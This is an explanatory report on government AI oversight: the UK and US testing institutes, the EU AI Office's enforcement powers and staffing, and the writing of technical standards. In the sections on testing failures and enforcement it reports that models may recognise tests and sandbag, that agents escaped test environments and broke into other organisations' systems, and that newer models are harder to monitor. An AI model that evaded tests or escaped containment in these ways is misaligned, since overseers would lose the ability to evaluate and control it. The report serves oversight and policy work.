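The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 to build evidence about advanced AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments needed to understand AI better to make effective policy on it. The United States founded its counterpart soon afterwards. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to evaluate American and "adversary" AI systems, according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. CAISI has since become CAISSI.

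| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department |
| Core funding | £60 million a year planned from 2026/27 | $10 million a year |
| Staff | About 250 in August 2025, some 90 of them technical | Less than a third of AISI's |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
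| Public reports on models | Continuing | Stopped in June 2026 |
| Leadership in late 2026 | Two directors | An acting director, who also heads NIST |

Estimates of the gap between the US and UK budgets differ mostly because they count different money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI. The second estimate uses $15 million for CAISI because it includes half of the $10 million that a government technology fund lent the agency over two years.

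DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (October 2026) converted £120 million into $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, eight times CAISSI's appropriation, and £66 million is about $89 million, 5.9 times CAISSI's funding including the loan. Both estimates are therefore reasonable, but the appropriation is the better guide to how many permanent staff CAISSI can afford.

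The gap between AISI's and CAISI's budgets will probably grow. The government announced £120 million in new money for AISI before its October budget, but neither Hürriyet Daily News nor The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports how many years it covers. If it were spread evenly over the four years of DSIT's plan, AISI would have £90 million a year, about 12 times CAISI's appropriation.

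In the United States, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He withdrew an amendment to provide that amount, which would exceed AISI's planned core funding.

CAISI and AISI differ in more than money. Transformer reports that people in Washington widely regard CAISI's technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, as among the strongest in the city. But the safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published for recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This may partly reflect what the companies chose to publish, since much of CAISI's work is now private.

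### Who does the work

Research engineers build the ranges, connect models to them and maintain the scoring software. They spend much of their time working out whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because the test was broken. They usually come from software or machine learning engineering, and experience running large, isolated computer systems helps. Domain experts decide which tasks resemble a real threat. A former penetration tester, who broke into companies' systems with the owners' permission, can tell whether a simulated network is realistic. A microbiologist can tell whether a model's instructions would work in a laboratory or only sound plausible. Domain experts also attempt the tasks themselves to provide human baselines.

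Evaluation scientists decide how many attempts each test needs, calculate the uncertainty in the results and stop colleagues from claiming more than the data supports. People trained in statistics, experimental psychology or machine learning research can do this work. Delivery leads negotiate dates and access with companies, keep testing on schedule before a release and get the results to officials in time. This job suits someone who has managed projects in government or a security agency and understands the method well enough to explain why a test can't be finished sooner.

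The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its staff in a way that roughly matches these roles. It says its technical staff, now more than 100, come from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the prime minister's office and the national security community. Domain expert posts are still worth looking for for penetration testers and biologists with no background in AI, because engineers can teach them to use the evaluation software much faster than an engineer could learn microbiology.

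AISI can also recruit more widely than many public bodies. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that it can employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles and pays more than ordinary civil service posts. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, compares it to a start-up within government. In the United States, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government. These suit engineers who don't want a permanent government career, but frequent departures make it harder to keep long-running tests consistent.

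### How the work fails

Government testers can lose access to models. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which AISI said no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access resumed after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, so it isn't clear how many models the dispute affected.

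The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI still depends on voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it reduce this dependence by doing more work that doesn't need early access, such as setting requirements for private testing firms and researching verification.

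A model may also recognise that it is being tested, for example because a simulated network has no employees and little traffic. It could then behave better than it would in real use or deliberately do badly. The problem is greatest when testers want to know what a model tends to do unprompted. It matters less in AISI's cyber ranges, where testers tell the model to attack and want its best performance. Testers can make the setting more realistic, read the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. None of these methods can rule out the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

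Even sound test results may not affect a government's decision. In 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model that prompted the export controls days before it went offline, and that CAISI's director at the time took part in technical briefings. But the outcome depended mostly on a struggle among cabinet members, White House aides and business leaders.

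Britain has a similar weakness. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee recommends a separate regulator that could delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. AISI would supply the evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. The EU's AI Office already does both testing and enforcement.

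Politicians can interfere with the testers, as they have at CAISI over the past two years. In 2025, Wired reported that staff had been told to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in the models they tested. In April 2026, the White House forced out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. The publication Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

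In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order on model testing. The centre continued to test models internally, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

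### Should testers work close to the White House?

In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, citing The Information. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The main argument for this arrangement is that the White House makes the decisions. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it now coordinates AI policy through this force, which has 120 days to report to President Trump. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the White House. The centre's limited role in the decision on Mythos and Fable supports this argument. Others told the Associated Press that the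 move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

AISI's influence also comes partly from its connections. Jade Leung, now its vice-chair, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, still write directly to the prime minister, as in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

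Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress CAISSI's findings to please technology companies. Outsiders would struggle to detect this now that the centre has stopped publishing. The removal of Burns suggests that the president's relationship with a company can affect who leads the agency that tests its models. Companies may become less willing to share unreleased models if they expect national security officials to use the results to delay them. Britain is an imperfect comparison because it has no major AI developers of its own and its ministers have less to lose from an unfavourable result.

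The objections to White House control over appointments and publication are strong, but those to testers briefing the president's advisers are much weaker. CAISI could give the advisers its results first and publish them later, without details that would help an attacker. The bill now before the House would write the centre into law, making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish, but the president could still ignore its advice.

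Keeping CAISI entirely within the Commerce Department wouldn't make it neutral, since that department exists to promote economic growth. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and national security expertise, or to the departments responsible for defence or diplomacy. The House bill would require a study of whether to move it out of NIST.

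## Enforcing AI laws from inside a regulator

Unlike the British and American testing institutes, the European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission set up the office in 2024 to carry out the EU AI Act, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026.

Developers' duties under the Act had already applied for a year. Article 53 generally requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

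Technology specialists at the office investigate possible breaches in teams with lawyers and operations staff. Their first cases arose from events in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

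### Monitoring developers

Much of the office's information comes from the developers. They send notifications and documents through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission, and must report serious incidents. The office also opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints about AI systems, and for companies that build products on another company's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the office to a systemic risk. A technology specialist helps decide which of these signals to examine more closely.

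The incident reports have already proved incomplete. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in November that officials had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Specialists therefore also have to follow technical papers, security news and companies' publications.

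The office usually talks to a developer first and keeps its formal powers for cases in which talking isn't enough. It has held technical discussions with developers about compliance since 2025, and CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office expects them to intensify.

### The first requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission require a developer to hand over documents and answer questions. Each request has to state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. The technology specialist mainly helps by making the questions precise. A company can answer "Do you monitor your model after release?" with just a yes, but it will find it harder to be vague when asked what share of agent sessions its software checks, what triggers an alert and how quickly a person responds.

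The office sent its first requests in August 2026, but accounts differ on the day. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers that deal with the office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, gives 29 August. That is too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the office had already sent requests to more than 30 companies. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

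Some of the requests concerned safety and security, covering how developers protect their models, use outside experts to test them and monitor them after release. Others went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal discussions. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

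The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but a developer that ignores a request about a general-purpose AI *model* risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a maximum of 1% for unanswered requests, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% limit to them too. Companies can decline to answer a "simple" request about an AI *system*, such as a chatbot, according to Mondaq.

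### Checking the answers

When the answers arrive, specialists check whether they are complete, consistent with each other and physically plausible. Suppose a developer says it trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Its documents also show that it used 20,000 chips for 30 days, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at top speed

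The developer's figure can be right only if the chips achieved about 15% of their top speed. At a more typical 40%, the run would have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold. The calculation gives the specialist a specific reason to ask for the cluster's usage records. It doesn't prove that the developer lied, because the chips may have stood idle or done other work.

Few outsiders can make such checks now. In an open letter to EU leaders, several non-profits and researchers argued that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

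On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk, it also wants to know about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies might answer with examples of a model's written reasoning, and a specialist would have to judge whether those examples were representative.

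The Act exempts some research activity, and the agents escaped during internal tests, but lawyers can't settle alone whether the exemption applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. One of the OpenAI models involved was its flagship, Sol, so a specialist might have to establish whether the agents used the version that customers could buy and, if not, whether the difference affected their behaviour.

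### Demanding access to a model

If the answers are insufficient, or the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. The European Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code, the hardware it runs on and its internal state while it runs. It can request as much access as the developer's own employees have.

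The decision must specify the form of access and the deadline, and can set minimum technical requirements such as speed. A specialist who leaves out the speed may get a connection too slow to use. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at its hacking range, so ten attempts could use a billion. That would take about 12 days at 1,000 tokens per second in total, but nearly four months at 100.

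The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logs of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the developer could see which abilities the office was investigating and prepare its defence, or train later models to pass the same tests.

Outside experts can run the evaluation for the office. The Commission has to consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, and whether they can keep the developer's secrets. It can choose experts directly from its scientific panel. The office is also building secure environments for its own tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That work is partly about security, since an office that holds a frontier model's weights becomes a target for theft.

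### Corrective measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In extreme cases, it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. A specialist then has to judge whether a commitment would fix the problem and whether it can be checked. For example, a promise that no test machine will have a route to the internet is easier to check than a promise to "improve the isolation of test environments".

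If there is preliminary evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The specialist may then have only a few days to explain how strong the evidence is.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond. The developer's outside technical experts can also see documents in the Commission's file, though not its internal papers. The specialist's method therefore has to stand up to people hired to find its weaknesses. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks a binding commitment or the corrective measures don't work, so somebody has to keep checking both.

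The maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, gives the Commission considerable leverage over the largest companies. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the €15 million limit applies.

No general-purpose AI case has got this far. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Newsit, but a spokesperson for the Commission said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information. Such proceedings could worsen relations with the Trump administration, which accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Political concerns can delay a case even when a specialist has produced convincing evidence.

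### The recruitment call for 2027

In July 2026, the AI Office invited applications for about 40 contract posts in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes four profiles: technology specialist, legal officer, operations specialist and paralegal. Most hires will join the safety unit or the regulation and compliance unit. The call divides technology specialists into ten sub-profiles, and the last column of the table gives an example of how each might contribute to a case.

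| Sub-profile | Expertise | Possible task in a case |
|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | Language models, agents, large-scale training | Judge whether a developer's account of its training is credible |
| Software engineering | Complex AI systems and the tools that run them | Build the office's test environments |
| Sociotechnical research | Experiments and surveys on AI's effects on society | Measure whether a model manipulates its users |
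| Security | Protecting weights, security audits, AI-enabled hacking | Find out whether an intruder could steal the weights |
| Safety | Evaluations, red-teaming, safety monitoring | Run an evaluation under Article 92 |
| Technical project management | Coordinating complex AI projects | Make sure access and staff are ready before a deadline |
| Audit and compliance | Checking AI systems against legal requirements | Look for gaps in a developer's documentation |
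| Risk areas | Loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation | Decide which threats an evaluation should cover |
| Infrastructure | AI chips, training clusters, hardware supply chain | Recalculate a model's training compute |
| Foresight and quantitative analysis | Forecasting, economics of AI, game theory | Predict which developers will soon pass the compute threshold |

Candidates can combine skills from several sub-profiles. The call sets no minimum years of experience for technology specialists, but lawyers need two years with a master's degree or three with a bachelor's. Enforcement experience in fields such as competition or data protection helps but isn't required.

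All candidates have to be EU citizens with thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of another. Before the Commission can hire them, they also have to pass CAST, a computer-based multiple-choice test run by the EU's recruitment office, EPSO. When they apply, they only have to register for the test, and the Commission invites the best matches to take it. Passing doesn't guarantee a job. Contracts are for one year at first, and the Commission can extend them to a total of six years. The posts are in Brussels and depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

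The deadline was 8 September 2026, so new candidates will have to wait for another call. They can still register in the CAST database, which is always open. The Commission hires contract staff for this unit only from that database.

### How many people work at the AI Office

Press reports give different figures for the office's staff, partly because they count different groups. *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (The Next Web) puts the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), published the same week, cites a Commission official's figure of 38 for the safety unit. Virkkunen had earlier given a figure of "over 40" in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).

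| Date | Figure | Who it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole office | Transformer |
| Before August 2026 | More than 140 | Whole office | Pisonero Hernández |
| Before August 2026 | Over 40 | Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July 2026 | 36 | Unit evaluating frontier models | The Next Web |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | Whole office, in six teams | Soares |
| 30 July 2026 | 38 | Safety unit | Soares |
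| 30 July 2026 | 34 | Regulation and compliance unit | Soares |
| Proposed for 2027 | 38 | Additional staff for enforcement | Soares |
| Recommended by 2030 | At least 160 | Supervision of general-purpose AI | Christoph |

The figures of 36, 38 and "over 40" almost certainly describe the same unit. They may differ because people joined and left, or because some counts include temporary staff. The official's figure of 38 is the most useful because it comes with a date and a breakdown by team.

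The 38 additional staff are a different group, and the matching number is a coincidence. The Associated Press reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the office by 38 people, but the Commission had only proposed the posts. These posts and the 40 or so contract posts in the July call both depend on the 2027 budget. They are probably largely the same jobs, because both are meant to strengthen enforcement in the same year.

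If so, the safety and compliance units would grow from 72 people to about 110, still about 50 short of the 160 that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends. The real gap is probably larger, since the two units also work on rules unrelated to general-purpose models. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 people in those units.

The office has also grown more slowly than planned. In autumn 2025 it intended to hire another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. By the end of July 2026 it had 145.

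Two senior posts stayed vacant even longer. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but Transformer reported that in autumn 2025 the office still had neither an adviser nor a head of the safety unit. In summer 2026, more than a year and a half after the deadline, the Commission announced that the adviser would be Alessandro Abate, a computer science professor at Oxford. The announcement did not mention a head of the safety unit, and it is unclear whether the unit now has a permanent one.

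### Regulators in EU countries and US states

The AI Office enforces the Act for general-purpose models, AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities cover most other systems. Since 2 December 2026, they have shared responsibility with the AI Office for enforcing a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

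Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to have enough staff who understand AI technology, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks. Their technical posts are a better fit for people who can test finished products, such as medical devices or software that ranks job applicants, than for specialists in frontier models. Many of these posts may not appear soon. Some countries have been slow to set up their authorities, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

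New York State has created an office called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to carry out the RAISE Act, its law on frontier AI. Large developers had to start registering in November 2026, and enforcement begins in January 2027. They will have to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours and file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks.

DIGIT's first full-time employee, announced in September, was its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office also needs technical staff to judge whether an incident report describes a software fault or a loss of control, and whether a quarterly assessment supports its conclusions. DIGIT must also publish a yearly report on the safety of frontier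 models, which will require people who can compare developers' evaluations.

SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, divides the technical work between agencies. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, so it needs people who can identify the urgent ones. The Department of Technology recommends updates to the definition of a frontier model, which is similar to BIS engineers' work on chip thresholds.

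Under California's register of auditors and Illinois's audit requirement, outsiders examine developers, so most of the technical jobs are in audit firms. A state that keeps a register still needs a few people who can judge whether an applicant is able to test a frontier model, and one that requires audits needs people who can spot a report that repeats the developer's claims without checking them.

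### How enforcement can fail

Slow recruitment is the most immediate problem in Brussels. Uuk told Transformer that hiring takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Citizenship rules exclude many experts, and informal pressure to balance nationalities delays appointments further. The office also lost at least two staff to AISI in 2025, though people have moved from AISI to Brussels too, including Friederike Grosse-Holz, who joined the safety unit. The people hired under the July call will start in 2027 at the earliest, months after the first answers arrived.

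Short contracts make this worse, because large cases take years. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In the Act's first year, the Commission opened several cases but fined nobody. A technology specialist who leaves after a one-year contract could hand an unfinished evaluation to someone who has to learn the case from the beginning.

The office has also struggled to get access to models. In spring 2026, the Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos without getting to test it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI offered access to one of its models. Since August, the Commission has been able to compel access, but the Act covers models placed on the EU market. A developer could argue that this excludes models it uses internally or shares with a few partners abroad,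 which are often the most capable. A company could also take the Commission to court and delay an evaluation until a newer model had replaced the one in dispute.

Finally, companies have far more experts than the office and know their own systems much better. Hiring independent evaluators only partly solves this. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to test frontier models as even smaller than the office's staff, and many of them have recently worked for the developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, recommends concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models.

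The office can also check a sample of each company's claims in depth, since a misleading answer is itself grounds for a fine. Suppose a developer makes 100 checkable claims and five are false. A team with time to investigate ten at random has a 42% chance of picking at least one false claim. With twice as many specialists, it could investigate 20, and the chance would rise to 68%. These figures assume that the specialists recognise any false claim they examine, so the chance of catching one also depends on their expertise.

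## Writing technical standards for AI

Many companies with duties under the EU AI Act make systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess credit. The Act states these companies' duties in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to use these standards, but a company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators start by assuming it meets the duties the standard covers.

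### The committees and how experts join

Two international organisations, ISO and the IEC, develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The members of all four organisations are national bodies, such as DIN in Germany or Standard Norge in Norway.

An expert usually joins a committee at their national standards body, which then appoints them to JTC 21 or SC 42. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian adviser with their own clients describes sitting on JTC 21. Through Standard Norge, the adviser also leads the group that collects Norwegian input on risk management, quality management and bias. Anyone in a member country can comment on a draft during its public enquiry without joining a committee, according to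 the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

In the United States, a private organisation, the American National Standards Institute, represents the country at ISO. NIST, the federal agency that houses CAISSI, employs its own scientists and publishes voluntary guidance, such as its July 2024 profile of the risks of generative AI. NIST can publish faster than ISO because it doesn't need a vote of national bodies, but its guidance doesn't give companies a presumption of conformity with any EU law.

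### How a standard is made

An ISO standard starts with a proposal, which members vote to accept or reject. SC 42 recently voted to start a project on evaluating large language models. For the AI Act, the Commission formally requested standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and amended the request in 2025. The request covers duties for high-risk systems, including data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and quality management. It doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, who can use a separate code of practice. Specialists in frontier models may therefore find less to do in JTC 21 than its importance suggests.

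A working group then drafts the text. Its members send comments, an editor proposes an answer to each one, and anyone who disagrees can ask the group to reconsider. The whole committee may hold an internal ballot. When JTC 21 held one on two drafts in June 2025, ETUC's task force met to prepare joint comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. Commission officials also read the AI Act drafts before public enquiry.

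During the enquiry, national bodies collect comments and vote. A draft needs support from enough members, representing enough of the population. It normally goes to a formal vote before publication. The national members must then adopt the standard as their own. Finally, the Commission checks the text against the law and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only after that reference is published.

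EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete the process. It covers how a provider organises and documents the development and maintenance of its AI systems. The draft failed its enquiry because too few members approved it and they represented too small a share of the population, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February. It also drew 1,288 comments. Discussing each for five minutes would have taken more than 13 working days, so the group planned a five-day meeting in London to discuss only the answers that members had challenged. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

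ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. The European Commission found it unsuitable for the EU AI Act's quality management requirement because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. Standards writers therefore need to understand the law a standard must support as well as the technology.

### Turning "appropriate" into a test

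Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". JTC 21's draft prEN 18229-2 is meant to provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" on accuracy and robustness. The Commission judges drafts against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, the tests should be reproducible, and the results should show objectively whether a product complies.

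Suppose a working group has to write such a requirement for software that screens job applications. The wording and numbers below are invented to show the choices involved.

| Choice | Too vague to test | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The system shall be accurate | The system shall reject no more than 10% of suitable applicants |
| Test data | Testers shall use good data | Testers shall use at least 300 suitable applicants from the jobs and countries where the provider sells the system, none of them in the training data |
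| Tolerance | The result shall be reliable | The system passes only if a true rejection rate of 10% or more would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time |
| Robustness | The system shall cope with errors | Adding two spelling mistakes to an application shall change no more than 2% of decisions |
| Evidence | The provider shall keep records | The provider shall keep the software version, test data, scoring code and results so that an auditor can repeat the test |

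The metric matters because accuracy can mislead. If 1,000 people apply and 100 are suitable, software that rejects everyone is right about 900 of them, or 90% accurate. The table instead counts the suitable people the software rejects. A group that cared more about employers' time would count the unsuitable people the software accepts.

The tolerance determines how much better than the limit a product has to perform. With 300 suitable applicants, the software can wrongly reject at most 21, or 7%. With 50, it can wrongly reject at most one, or 2%. More test data makes it easier for a good product to pass, but if one applicant in ten is suitable, finding 300 means reading about 3,000 applications. Small companies may struggle to afford that.

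The group has to decide which changes a robust system should withstand. Spelling mistakes are easy to simulate, but new CV styles and changes in the job market are harder. SC 42's draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, could help with the calculations, but the group still has to choose the changes.

Whether 10% is the right limit depends on how much harm a wrong rejection does compared with the cost of a better system, and no calculation can settle that. JTC 21 also has to write standards for many sectors, and a limit that suits recruitment could be far too loose for medical devices. The group could instead require each provider to set its own limit, justify it and test against it in a prescribed way. That would work for more products, but two competitors could then choose very different limits and both comply. Commission officials reviewed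 all the drafts in February 2025, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the requirements.

### Why the AI Act's standards are late

The Commission's first request set a deadline of 30 April 2025. EN 18286 took effect almost 18 months after that, and the other standards are further behind.

| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal, October 2026 |
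| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent for public enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry stage from 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Final working group draft due to go to the Commission, about February 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias, and the quality of datasets | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC agreed in October 2025 to skip the formal vote on any draft that passed its enquiry and to leave the comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They also planned a small drafting group to finish the most delayed texts. The law firm CMS reported several committee members' warnings that this could undermine consensus. EN 18286 then failed its enquiry, so it could not skip the formal vote.

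The delay in the standards contributed to the postponement of the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. When the Commission proposed the change, Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to be ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

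Legal 500 points out that these dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards aren't ready. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, prEN 18229-1 would take effect around the start of September 2027, leaving companies three months to adapt.

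In October 2026, the Commission proposed wider changes that would cut the average time to produce a European standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the changes include clearer deadlines and clearer rules on "common specifications", which the Commission can use when full standards aren't ready. In February 2026, the Commission had said it wasn't planning such specifications for the AI Act, though it might issue guidance to fill gaps.

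### Time and money

Nobody seems to publish how many hours JTC 21's experts work or who pays each of them, but the meeting dates in ETUC's February 2026 newsletter give some idea of the time involved. The working group on transparency and accuracy scheduled meetings on five dates between 7 January and 12 February, and the whole committee planned a three-day meeting in March. Attending all of them would have meant meetings on eight days in about ten weeks, besides reading drafts and writing comments. Experts who also followed the groups on datasets and quality management would have had another eight days of meetings.

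Employers, clients or the experts themselves pay for most of this time. The EU funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standards work. Together, their grants average about €4.2 million a year for all subjects, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small companies | €1.65 million |
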